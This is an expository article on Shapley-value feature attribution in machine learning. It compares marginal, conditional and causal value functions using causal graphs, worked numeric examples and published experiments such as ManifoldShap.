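# Causal graphs behind Shapley feature attribution: real-world features, model inputs and latent confounders

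## Shapley values, causal graphs and hidden common causes

Feature attribution is a branch of explainable machine learning. It divides a single prediction of a trained model, such as a credit score or a sales forecast, among the features, which are the model's input variables. The best-known methods use a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing a game's payoff among its players according to what each contributes. In feature attribution, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed this use in 2010, but, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues recount in *shapr* (2025), it became widely known only with Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the name SHAP.

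Several versions of the method now exist, and they can give different attributions even with only two correlated features. Suppose X1 and X2 both have mean zero and E[X2 | x1] = 0.8·x1, so X2 averages 0.8 when X1 equals 1. A model computes f = 10·x2 and does not use X1. For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, it predicts 20. Its average prediction is 0, so the two attributions must sum to 20. Marginal Shapley values give X1 0, conditional Shapley values give it 4, and asymmetric Shapley values give it 8 if they place X1 before X2. X2 receives the remainder each time. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) presents this set-up with letters in place of 0.8 and 10.

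A feature outside the model's formula can receive credit only through its connection with a feature inside it, and that connection can have different causes. Suppose X1 is the season, X2 is the temperature, and the model forecasts bicycle rentals. Season affects temperature, so there is a case for giving season some of the credit. Suppose instead that X1 is obesity, X2 is sleep apnoea, and an unmeasured genetic predisposition causes both. Changing X1 would then not change X2, so the case for crediting X1 is much weaker. Both examples, which Heskes and colleagues also use, are compatible with exactly the same correlation between X1 and X2. Much of the spread between 0, 4 and 8 arises because the methods assume different causal graphs.

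### Averaging over orders

Let N be the set of all n features. A value function v assigns a number to every coalition S, which is a subset of N. Here v(S) is the expected prediction when only the values of the features in S are known, so v(∅) is the average prediction and v(N) is the prediction for the case being explained.

Now make the features known one at a time, in some order. The contribution of feature i in that order is the change in v at the moment when i joins. The Shapley value φi is the average of this contribution over all n! orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same features precede i gives the usual formula:

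φi = Σ (over all S ⊆ N without i) of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after i.

Two features give two orders and four coalitions. In the example, three of the four coalition values are beyond dispute. The average prediction is v(∅) = 0. Once x2 = 2 is known, the prediction is 20 whatever the value of X1, so v({2}) = 20 and v({1,2}) = 20. The remaining value, c = v({1}), is the expected prediction when only x1 = 1 is known.

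- If X1 comes first, it contributes c − 0 = c, and X2 then contributes 20 − c.
- If X2 comes first, it contributes 20, and X1 then contributes 20 − 20 = 0.

The averages are φ1 = c/2 and φ2 = 20 − c/2. Methods that use both orders can therefore give different results here only if they use different values of c. Asymmetric Shapley values also drop one of the orders. In larger problems, the 2^n coalitions are too many to evaluate one by one, so software usually works from a sample. This computational difficulty is separate from the question of what v(S) should be.

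Shapley proved that his is the only rule of division with four properties:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), so that the attribution accounts for the whole gap between this prediction and the average one.
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φi = 0.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φi = φj.
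- Linearity: the attribution for a·v + b·w is a times the attribution for v plus b times the attribution for w.

Efficiency holds because, in any single order, the contributions are successive differences of v, so the intermediate values cancel and leave v(N) − v(∅). Heskes and colleagues point out that efficiency therefore holds under any weighting of the orders, while symmetry needs equal weights. This is why the asymmetric attribution of 8 to X1 and 12 to X2 still sums to v(N) − v(∅).

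All four properties are guarantees about v, not about the model f. The model f = 10·x2 does not depend on X1, but X1 is a null player only if c = 0. For any other c, the null-player property does not restrict X1's share. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the distinction between v and f to resolve the apparent paradox that an attribution can satisfy the null-player property for v and still give credit to an input that f never uses.

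Symmetry leads to the same confusion even when the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = x1 + x2, where each feature is either 1 or 2, and X1 equals 2 with probability 0.9 and X2 with probability 0.5. When x1 = x2 = 2, the Shapley values are 0.1 and 0.5, although f treats its two inputs alike and both have the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that v is not symmetric here, because the features have different averages, 1.9 and 1.5, and the value farther from its average moves the prediction farther from the average prediction. The reply seems right, and it shows that we can conclude little about a model from the properties until someone has chosen v.

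Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem has the same limit. They start from differently worded requirements (local accuracy, missingness and consistency) and arrive at the same formula, but the theorem holds for a given rule that turns "these features are present" into an input for the model. A different rule gives a different answer, which is equally unique.

### Filling in the missing features

Unlike a game, which can go ahead without some of its players, a trained model usually cannot run without some of its inputs. An older method, Shapley regression values, gets around this by training a separate model on every subset of the features. For regression models trained on squared error, the best possible model on the features in a subset S predicts E[Y | X_S = x_S], the average outcome among cases that share those values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this is equivalent to averaging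 the best full model's predictions over the missing features, given the observed values of the known ones. Retraining therefore relies on an implicit distribution for the missing features.

Most current methods keep the one trained model and average its output over values that the missing features might have taken. They then need to state a distribution for those values. Write x_S for the known values and X_R for the features outside S. Three value functions recur in the literature:

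- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R drawn from its ordinary joint distribution, whatever x_S may be.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], with X_R drawn from its distribution among cases that share the observed values x_S.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)], with X_R drawn from the distribution that would result if someone set the real-world features in S to x_S.

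The marginal version only requires taking rows from the data, overwriting the columns in S with the values of the case being explained, running the model on each row and averaging the results. The conditional version requires an estimate, for every coalition, of how the missing features are distributed given the known ones. Jullum and colleagues provide a range of estimators for this version, some of which sample from an estimated distribution while others fit a regression. The causal version requires a causal graph as well as the data. A further variant, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls joint-marginal, draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution, so it also discards the correlations among the missing features.

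According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Users can easily make that choice without noticing. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation. To make it computable, they approximated that expectation by assuming independent features, which gives the marginal version. Jullum and colleagues find that almost all popular packages compute only marginal values. The split between definition and practice persists in the literature. Of two papers from February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* finds that the marginal version has become dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard.

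The terminology is also confusing. Many authors call marginal Shapley values "interventional", for a reason that depends on a particular causal graph. Because that name was already in use, Heskes and colleagues chose "causal" for values based on interventions on features that may affect one another.

### Observing a value and setting it

The causal value function differs from the conditional one in using the do operator, whose meaning depends on a causal graph. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) begins with a structural equation model, which consists of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of observed variables, and, for each observed variable, a function that computes its value from some of the other variables. The graph has an arrow to each observed variable from every variable that its function uses. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. The descendants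 of A are all the variables that can be reached from A by following arrows forwards. Most causal graphs contain no loops, so they are usually called directed acyclic graphs.

An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function that normally computes X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of X.

Conditioning on X = x leaves all the functions intact and selects the cases in which X equals x. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that the conditional distribution describes the outcomes we would encounter if X happened to equal x, while the interventional distribution describes those we would encounter if we set X to x. For example, selecting the hot days of a year yields mostly summer days, but heating a city artificially would not change the season. Observing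 a variable gives information about its causes and about other effects of those causes, whereas intervening on it changes only that variable and its effects. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) traces the differences between conditional and do-based attributions on its test graph to these two kinds of information from observation.

The common cause is often missing from the data. It is then called a latent confounder and drawn as a two-headed arrow, so X1 ↔ X2 means that something unobserved influences both X1 and X2. A hidden variable may have more than two children, but pairwise arrows are enough for most purposes. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) cites Verma's result that for any causal model with unobserved variables, there is another that encodes the same conditional independences and gives each unobserved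 variable exactly two observed children.

Latent confounders matter because experiments on the features are rarely possible, so the effect of an intervention must be inferred from observational data. Pearl calls a causal quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the graph's assumptions and agree on the distribution of the observed variables also agree on that quantity. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) notes that every effect is identifiable in a graph without two-headed arrows. In graphs with such arrows, some effects are identifiable and others are not. For instance, if X causes Y and a latent confounder affects both, the observed distribution does not determine how much of their association is due to X's effect on Y and how much is due to the confounder. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do, is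 complete for this problem, meaning that an effect is not identifiable if repeated use of the rules cannot remove the do.

### Adjusting for the other features

Janzing and colleagues use a small graph in which a latent confounder is harmless. An unobserved Z causes X1, X2 and X3, which all cause Y, and there are no other arrows. The aim is to find how the average of Y responds when X1 takes the value x1.

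Give the graph some numbers. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of X1, X2 and X3 copies Z with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise, independently of the other two, and Y = X1 + X2 + X3. The average of Y is 1.5. Among cases with X1 = 1, Z is probably 1 as well (the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9), and so the averages of X2 and X3 rise from 0.5 to 0.82 each. Hence

E[Y | X1 = 1] = 1 + 0.82 + 0.82 = 2.64.

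Setting X1 to 1 cuts the arrow from Z to X1. The value of X1 then carries no news about Z, X2 and X3 keep their averages of 0.5, and

E[Y | do(X1 = 1)] = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

Observing X1 changes the expected outcome by 1.14, while intervening on it changes the expected outcome by 0.5. The other 0.64 is due to X2 and X3, which tend to be high when X1 is high, although X1 does not affect them.

The general formulas differ in one term:

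E[Y | X1 = x1] = Σ (over x2, x3) of E[Y | x1, x2, x3] · p(x2, x3 | x1)

E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = Σ (over x2, x3) of E[Y | x1, x2, x3] · p(x2, x3)

The second formula is an instance of back-door adjustment. A back-door path from X1 to Y is a path that starts with an arrow into X1, and this graph has two: X1 ← Z → X2 → Y and X1 ← Z → X3 → Y. Such paths produce association without any effect of X1. Holding a variable constant blocks a path that passes through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. A set of variables meets Pearl's back-door criterion if it contains no descendant of X1 and blocks every back-door path. X2 and X3 together meet the criterion here. Averaging over any such set, as in the second formula, gives the effect of the intervention. *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) extends the criterion to types of graph that allow for arbitrarily many hidden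 variables.

The adjustment formula does not contain Z because Z can be summed out. The intervention leaves p(z) and p(x2, x3 | z) unchanged, and Y depends on Z only through the three features. The expected outcome is therefore the average of E[Y | x1, x2, x3] over z, x2 and x3, with weights p(z) · p(x2, x3 | z). Summing these weights over z gives p(x2, x3), which we can estimate from data on X2 and X3 alone.

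This requires that Z have no direct arrow to Y. If it had one, the path X1 ← Z → Y would stay open after adjustment for X2 and X3, and we would have to measure Z. This is a constant concern with real outcomes, but not with a model's predictions, because a deterministic model computes its output only from its inputs. If Y = f(X1, X2, X3), then E[Y | x1, x2, x3] = f(x1, x2, x3), and the adjustment formula becomes the marginal value function for the coalition {1}. On this graph, intervening on a feature is therefore equivalent to ignoring its correlations with the missing features.

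*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes marginal values as interventions under a graph with no dependencies between the features. The graph with Z supports this description if "dependencies" means causal arrows from one feature to another. The features can still be statistically dependent, as long as the dependence comes from a common cause. Some of that dependence remains after the intervention because X2 and X3 still follow Z, so they must be drawn together from p(x2, x3). In the numerical case, both equal 1 with probability 0.41, but drawing them separately, as the joint-marginal variant does, would make that probability 0.25.

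An arrow from X1 to X2 would change the result. X2 would then be a descendant of X1, so the back-door criterion would not allow adjusting for it. Averaging over p(x2, x3) would keep X2 at its original distribution and miss any effect X1 has through X2. If X1 were season and X2 temperature, the average would pair midwinter with temperatures from the whole year. Real features often cause one another. Janzing and colleagues nevertheless defend the marginal value function for all such cases, by applying the intervention to the model's inputs and leaving the real-world features they record unchanged.

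## Separating the model's inputs from the real-world features

The temperature outside and the temperature entered into a bicycle-rental model normally have the same value, but they are different variables. Typing 30 °C into the model in midwinter changes the rental forecast but not the weather. Janzing and colleagues base their defence of marginal Shapley values on this distinction. Their causal graph contains the real-world features X̃1, …, X̃n, the model inputs X1, …, Xn and the output Y. An arrow runs from each real-world feature to its corresponding input, and from each input to Y. No arrows run between inputs or from inputs to real-world features.

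Y is the number the program computes. The actual number of rentals is a separate variable with its own causes, and Rozenfeld (2024) draws a separate graph for it in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. Arrows in the two graphs can point in opposite directions. For example, a disease causes a patient's symptoms, but the symptom values entered into a diagnostic model cause the diagnosis it outputs.

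### How the marginal average follows

Written as a structural equation model, the graph has three parts:

- The real-world features have some joint distribution, which results from whatever causes operate among them.
- Each input copies its feature, so Xj = X̃j.
- The model computes Y = f(X1, …, Xn).

Now apply do(X_S = x_S) to the inputs in a coalition S, and write X_R for the remaining inputs.

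1. For each j in S, the constant xj replaces the copying rule Xj = X̃j. On the graph, this removes the arrow from X̃j to Xj.
2. Every other rule stays in force. The real-world features keep their joint distribution, because no input has any effect on them.
3. The remaining inputs still copy their features, so X_R keeps the joint distribution p(x_R) that it has in the data.
4. The model receives the fixed values x_S together with this X_R, and its average output is

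E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ (over x_R) of f(x_S, x_R) · p(x_R) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

The last expression is the marginal value function. If we instead selected the cases with X_S = x_S, the copying rule would still hold for them, and the weights would be p(x_R | x_S).

Causal relations among the real-world features affect the result only through p(x_R). If season affects temperature, then X̃2 depends on the actual season, which doesn't change when we overwrite the season column. If a hidden cause links obesity and sleep apnoea, it still affects both after the intervention, which disconnects only the obesity entry from it. Any two graphs of the real-world features that produce the same joint distribution therefore give the same v(S), and we can estimate that distribution from data.

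The back-door criterion leads to the same conclusion. An arrow from X̃1 to X̃2 makes X̃2 a descendant of X̃1, but it does not make X2 a descendant of X1, so adjusting for X2 is always allowed. With two features, the back-door path is X1 ← X̃1 → X̃2 → X2 → Y if the first feature causes the second, and X1 ← X̃1 ↔ X̃2 → X2 → Y if a latent confounder links them. Adjusting for X2 blocks both paths. Janzing and colleagues therefore need to know only that the inputs cause the output, not how the real-world features are causally related.

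The two-layer graph fits only if each model input can be adjusted separately, which depends on how the software works. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with an engineered feature X3 = X1·X2. If the program computes X3 from the other two inputs, then X1 and X2 both have arrows to X3, and setting X1 also changes X3. The graph then fits only if the intervention comes after that step and can overwrite each of the three inputs separately.

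### The two-feature example

For f = 10·x2, we still need the value of c = v({1}). Under the two-layer graph, we find it by setting X1 to 1 in every row and leaving X2 unchanged. X2 still averages 0, so c = 10 · 0 = 0. X1 therefore receives an attribution of c/2 = 0, and X2 receives the full 20.

This attribution is the same whether X1 and X2 are season and temperature or obesity and sleep apnoea. In any linear model, fixing Xj at xj changes the average output by its coefficient times (xj − E[Xj]), whichever other inputs are already fixed, so that product is the marginal Shapley value regardless of how the features are correlated.

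Whether season should be attributed 0 depends on the question. If a programmer asks which entries the forecast depends on, the right answer is that the season entry has no effect. That answer may not help a city planner who asks why the forecast is high today, since the season helped make the day warm. The planner's question is about an intervention on X̃1, and answering it requires a graph of the real-world features.

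### Quantitative Input Influence

The idea of intervening on inputs is older than SHAP. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) proposed it for auditing automated decisions, and Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that the paper contains all of their own ideas, at least implicitly. Its main example is a system that helps a moving company hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and they correlate with each other and with the decisions. Which of them the system uses matters legally, because an employer accused of discrimination might be able to defend using lifting ability as a business necessity.

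Suppose the system approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces the gender entry of every woman with a random value, and the number approved does not change. The analyst then does the same with lifting ability, and women's hiring rises by 20%. So the system responds to lifting ability, although its decisions also correlate with gender. Datta and colleagues define the influence of input i as

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X with entry i drawn afresh),

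where Q is the quantity of interest. It may be the outcome for one person, the approval rate of a group, or the difference between the rates of two groups. The last choice helps to find proxies: if redrawing lifting ability narrows the gap between men and women, that entry is one source of the gap.

Changing one entry at a time can miss influence that several entries have together. If a classifier accepts only people who are both old and rich, changing just the age or just the income of a young, poor applicant makes no difference. Datta and colleagues tested a census-type dataset and found that for more than half of the 19,537 people, no single entry influenced the classification. They therefore redraw sets of entries and use the Shapley value to divide the joint influence among them.

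Their calculation starts with the complete case and randomises entries, whereas the marginal value function starts with the average and fixes entries. The Shapley values for a single prediction are still identical. Randomising the entries in S lowers the expected output by v(N) − v(N∖S), where v is the marginal value function. Feature i therefore contributes the same amount in any order of randomising as it does when features are fixed in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. Kumar and colleagues describe Quantitative Input Influence as drawing each random entry from its own distribution, which would correspond to the joint-marginal variant. Datta and colleagues' definition for sets draws the entries jointly, so it matches marginal Shapley values exactly.

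### Why SHAP software calls this "interventional"

TreeExplainer, the part of the SHAP package for models made of decision trees, has an option named "interventional" that computes marginal Shapley values. The SHAP documentation describes the option as handling dependence between features by the rules of causal inference, and cites the 2020 conference version of Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's paper. The name is accurate for do(X_S = x_S) on the two-layer graph, but the software does not estimate what would happen if someone changed a real-world feature.

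Since version 0.47, the default has been "auto". It selects "interventional" if the user supplies a background dataset, whose rows provide values for the missing features. The documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows. Without a background dataset, "auto" selects "tree_path_dependent", which uses the number of training examples that reached each leaf. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) already described the interventional algorithm as the default whenever users provide reference data. Omitting the background dataset, an optional argument, can thus change the value function, and a user who does not know this may compare attributions that measure different things.

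Kumar and colleagues classify the tree-path method as conditional, but it only roughly approximates exact conditional Shapley values. They note that it cannot credit a feature absent from the trees, because the trees contain no information about that feature's distribution. In the two-feature example, if the tree splits only on X2, X1 receives zero under either option, whereas its exact conditional value is 4.

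*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that attributions become causal only under assumptions about the data, and that authors rarely state these assumptions. The two-layer graph needs very few of them to support a claim about the model's inputs. A claim that raising a customer's actual income would change a credit score needs many more, since income may affect savings, debt and other inputs.

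### Inputs that describe nobody

The main objection to marginal Shapley values is that overwriting some columns but not others creates impossible cases. To explain a prediction for an adult driver, the software sets the licence entry to "yes" in rows from the whole population, including those of 12-year-olds. The training data contain no licensed children, but the model's output for these altered rows still affects the adult's attribution. Rozenfeld illustrates the problem with a similar combination of age and licence.

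To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model predicts how far a person drives each year, in thousands of kilometres. Its two inputs are whether the person is an adult or a child and whether they have a licence.

| Person | Share of population | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with a licence | 1/2 | 8 |
| Adult without a licence | 1/4 | 0 |
| Child without a licence | 1/4 | 0 |
| Child with a licence | 0 | k |

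The average prediction is 4, and the case to explain is an adult with a licence, whose prediction is 8. If only the age entry is fixed, half the rows have a licence, and the average remains 4. If only the licence entry is fixed, three quarters of the rows are adults and one quarter are children, so

v({licence}) = ¾ · 8 + ¼ · k = 6 + k/4.

The Shapley values are 1 − k/8 for age and 3 + k/8 for the licence. Age and the licence therefore receive 1 and 3 when k = 0, 0 and 4 when k = 8, and −9 and 13 when k = 80. Yet all these models make identical predictions for everyone in the population, so no test on real people could tell them apart.

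Kumar and colleagues conclude that intervening on some of a case's features is inherently misleading for a model trained on a particular distribution. Deliberate manipulation makes the problem more serious. They cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built classifiers that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial rows that SHAP creates, so the resulting attributions made the classifiers look fair.

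One reply is that the model's output for these inputs is part of the function it computes. With k = 8, the program ignores age. With k = 0, it predicts driving only for people who are both adult and licensed. The attributions correctly reflect this difference, which would matter to an engineer who wants to know what happens after a data-entry error. On this view, the objection does not affect the derivation from the two-layer graph, which holds for any function f.

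Rozenfeld similarly replies that sparse data and poor extrapolation are practical difficulties that users can often at least partly remedy, and that the marginal approach remains sound in theory. This is convincing for rare combinations, because more data would improve the model there, but less so for the licensed child, because no amount of real data can determine k. The value of k therefore depends on the learning algorithm, and the attribution for an ordinary adult depends on k. Anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour towards actual people has a good reason to exclude such rows.

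### Restricting the average to plausible inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a way to exclude them. Two of the three also wrote the paper that introduced the two-layer graph. Their method, ManifoldShap, requires a region Z of plausible inputs and uses the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

On the two-layer graph, this means creating the same overwritten rows as before, discarding those outside Z and averaging the model's output over the rest. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values for any coalition differ by at most δ, no matter how much the models differ outside Z.

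In the driving example, let Z contain the three combinations that occur. Fixing the licence now leaves only adults, so v({licence}) = 8. The other coalition values stay the same. Age receives 0 and the licence receives 4 for every k.

The restriction brings back some of the dependence that the intervention had removed. Once the licence entry is fixed at "yes", the average excludes children, so the entry again carries information about age. A second model ignores the licence and predicts 8 for every adult and 0 for every child, with an average prediction of 6. For an adult with a licence, marginal Shapley values assign 2 to age and 0 to the licence. Under the restriction, fixing either entry alone raises the average from 6 to 8, so each receives 1, and the licence gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

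Taufiq and colleagues prove that, on the two-layer graph, an unused input is certain to receive zero credit if Z is a product set, meaning that the permitted values of each input do not depend on the other inputs. Rules such as "no licence below a certain age" violate this condition, and such rules are the reason for restricting inputs to Z. Taufiq and colleagues defend the non-zero credit because a model that ignores an input can agree throughout Z with a model that uses it. In the extreme case where two features are always equal, the models f = x1 and f = x2 agree on every possible input, so an attribution based only on possible inputs cannot give the unused feature zero in both models and still add up to the required total.

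How much causal accuracy ManifoldShap loses depends on the region Z. No distribution confined to Z is closer to the unrestricted interventional distribution than the one ManifoldShap uses, as measured by total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any event). A larger Z brings the values closer to the unrestricted ones but admits more rows on which the model has had little training. Users can define Z by a minimum data density, by the share of the data it must contain, or with a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic rows, and this choice can change the attribution.

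The total to be divided can also change. Restricted values add up to f(x) − E[f(X) | X ∈ Z], so if Z leaves out rare but real people, f(x) is compared with the average prediction for everyone else. In the driving example, Z contains the whole population, so the total is still 4.

Engineered features create another problem. If X3 always equals X1·X2, the possible inputs form a surface inside a three-dimensional space. With continuous features, a row with fixed x1 and x2 and an independently drawn X3 has probability zero of landing on that surface, so the average over rows on the surface is undefined. The user must expand the surface into a region with volume, which lets in combinations that cannot occur. Taufiq and colleagues report that the loss of causal accuracy is most evident when the plausible inputs are sparse or low-dimensional.

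Taufiq and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulation with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.85. X1 affects X2, and the output equals X1. Across 500 cases, unrestricted interventional values always ranked X1 first. ManifoldShap ranked the unused X2 first in 4% of cases, and conditional Shapley values did so in more than 30%. They then added 5·X2 to the output, but only outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. With this change, unrestricted values ranked X2 above X1 in more than half of the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

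They also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, this time using the two-layer graph. Their classifier used only race inside Z and only two made-up columns outside it. Marginal Shapley values ranked a made-up column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap because the classifier changed its behaviour exactly at the boundary of Z, the region ManifoldShap used. A real attacker could choose a different boundary, and Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against changes inside Z.

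## Conditional averages and the causal links they imply

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages only as an approximation. For linear models, they simplified this approximation further to a single model run with every missing feature set to its average.

In the two-feature example, the conditional value of c = v({1}) is 10 · 0.8 = 8, so X1 receives 4. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, 4 is correct and the marginal attribution of 0 is an approximation error. Janzing and colleagues instead think that 0 is correct, and that the software gives this answer because it departs from the definition.

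### Estimating the conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accepted the definition and tried to remove the error. They started from Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, which samples coalitions and finds the Shapley values by weighted regression. They kept that part and changed only how the algorithm fills in the missing features. They proposed four ways of doing so:

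- Gaussian: treat the features as jointly normal, estimate their means and covariances, and draw the missing features from the conditional normal distribution that follows.
- Gaussian copula: convert each feature to a normal scale, draw the missing features there, and convert the draws back. This keeps the shape of each feature's own distribution.
- Empirical: give each training row a weight that depends on how close its values for the known features are to those of the case, and take the weighted average of the model's output.
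- Combined: use the empirical method when at most three features are known, and one of the other two methods for larger coalitions, where few training rows are close to the case.

In the empirical method, a bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With a very large bandwidth, every row counts equally and the method gives the same marginal average as Kernel SHAP.

Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, for which they could compute the exact conditional values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, all their methods beat Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. A harder test used ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a tree-based model. Kernel SHAP's average error per feature was 1.182, and TreeSHAP's was 1.181, although they had expected TreeSHAP to handle dependence better. Combining the empirical and Gaussian methods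 reduced the error to 0.199.

They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the combined method found that one group of features raised the predicted risk more than any other group, while Kernel SHAP found that the same group lowered it the most. So the choice of value function can reverse an explanation a bank might give a customer.

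### A feature that duplicates another

Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage such improvements to SHAP, and they mention the work of Aas and colleagues by name. Their main example has two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model is f = x1, so it ignores X2. For a case with x1 = x2 = 1, the coalition values are:

| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
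|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 |

With conditional averages, the feature that comes first contributes 1/2 and the other contributes nothing, so each receives 1/4. With marginal averages, X1 contributes 1/2 in both orders and X2 contributes nothing, so they receive 1/2 and 0. Janzing and colleagues conclude that conditional values are flawed because they credit X2, although changing that input never changes the output.

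Whether this is a flaw depends on what we want to know. The models f = x1, f = x2 and f = (x1 + x2)/2 make the same prediction for every case that can occur, and the conditional values are 1/4 and 1/4 for all three. The marginal values are 1/2 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1/2 for the second, and 1/4 and 1/4 for the third. An engineer who wants to know which column the model reads needs the marginal values. Someone who only wants to know which facts about a person go with a high prediction doesn't need to distinguish between the three models.

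### The formula for correlated features

The two-feature example is a case of partial correlation. Take f = β1·x1 + β2·x2, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If they are jointly normal, then E[X2 | x1] = ρ·x1 and E[X1 | x2] = ρ·x2, so that

v({1}) = β1·x1 + ρ·β2·x1

v({2}) = β2·x2 + ρ·β1·x2

Averaging over the two orders gives the formula that Rozenfeld uses:

φ1 = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)·(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

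φ2 = β2·x2 + (ρ/2)·(β1·x2 − β2·x1)

The first term in each line is the marginal Shapley value. The second term has a fairly simple meaning, though Rozenfeld finds it difficult to interpret. Given x1, we expect the part of the model that uses X2 to contribute ρ·β2·x1, and the second term adds half of that amount to X1's attribution. It also subtracts half of what we expect the part that uses X1 to contribute, given x2.

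With β1 = 0, β2 = 10, ρ = 0.8, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, X1 receives 0.4 · 10 = 4 and X2 receives 20 − 4 = 16. If x1 were −1 instead, X1 would receive −4 and X2 would receive 24. In the bicycle forecast, this second case would be a warm day in a cold season. The season made a low forecast likely, so the temperature receives extra credit for the high forecast.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, ran a simulation with f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and a case where every feature equals 1. With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If only X2 and X3 are correlated, with correlation ρ, the formula gives them 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

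### Experiments with the answer built in

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments to show that marginal values are better. In the simulations, they used linear models with normally distributed features and drew new coefficients and covariances at random in each of 1,000 runs. The first simulation had three features, one of which had a coefficient of zero, and the second had ten, three of which had coefficients of zero. They compared the marginal values from SHAP and the conditional values from shapr, the software by Aas and colleagues, with a reference value for each feature, αj·(xj − E[Xj]), which is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

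They then repeated the comparison on smartphone sensor data, with 10,299 samples of 561 features recorded during daily activities. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained a randomly chosen sample. They left out the person's activity, which they regard as a common cause of the features. The published histograms show marginal values closer to the reference in both experiments. In the simulations, results were most accurate for features with a coefficient of zero.

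The experiments' outcome was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model αj·(xj − E[Xj]) is the marginal Shapley value by definition. Estimates of the marginal values can therefore differ from it only through sampling error, while estimates of the conditional values also differ by the gap between the two definitions. In the two-feature example, exact marginal values would have an error of 0, and exact conditional values would be off by 4 for each feature.

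Aas and colleagues' simulations have the same problem in reverse. Their reference is the exact conditional value, so here the marginal values would be wrong by 4. Their results help someone who already wants conditional values to choose an estimator, but they can't show that conditional values are the right thing to estimate. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) advise against benchmarking importance methods against each other unless the methods target the same notion of relevance, and neither set of experiments meets that condition.

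A linear prediction's distance from the average is a sum with one term per feature. The reference used by Janzing and colleagues gives each feature its own term, which seems natural but assumes that a feature can receive credit only through that term. The two sides disagree about exactly this assumption.

### Does conditioning add causal arrows?

Rozenfeld objects to conditional values on different grounds, arguing that they implicitly assume causal links between the features. If X1 causes X2 and the cause is credited first, X1 receives v({1}) − v(∅) = 8 and X2 receives the remaining 12. If X2 causes X1 instead, X2 receives 20 and X1 receives 0. Averaging the two results gives 4 for X1 and 16 for X2, which are the conditional Shapley values.

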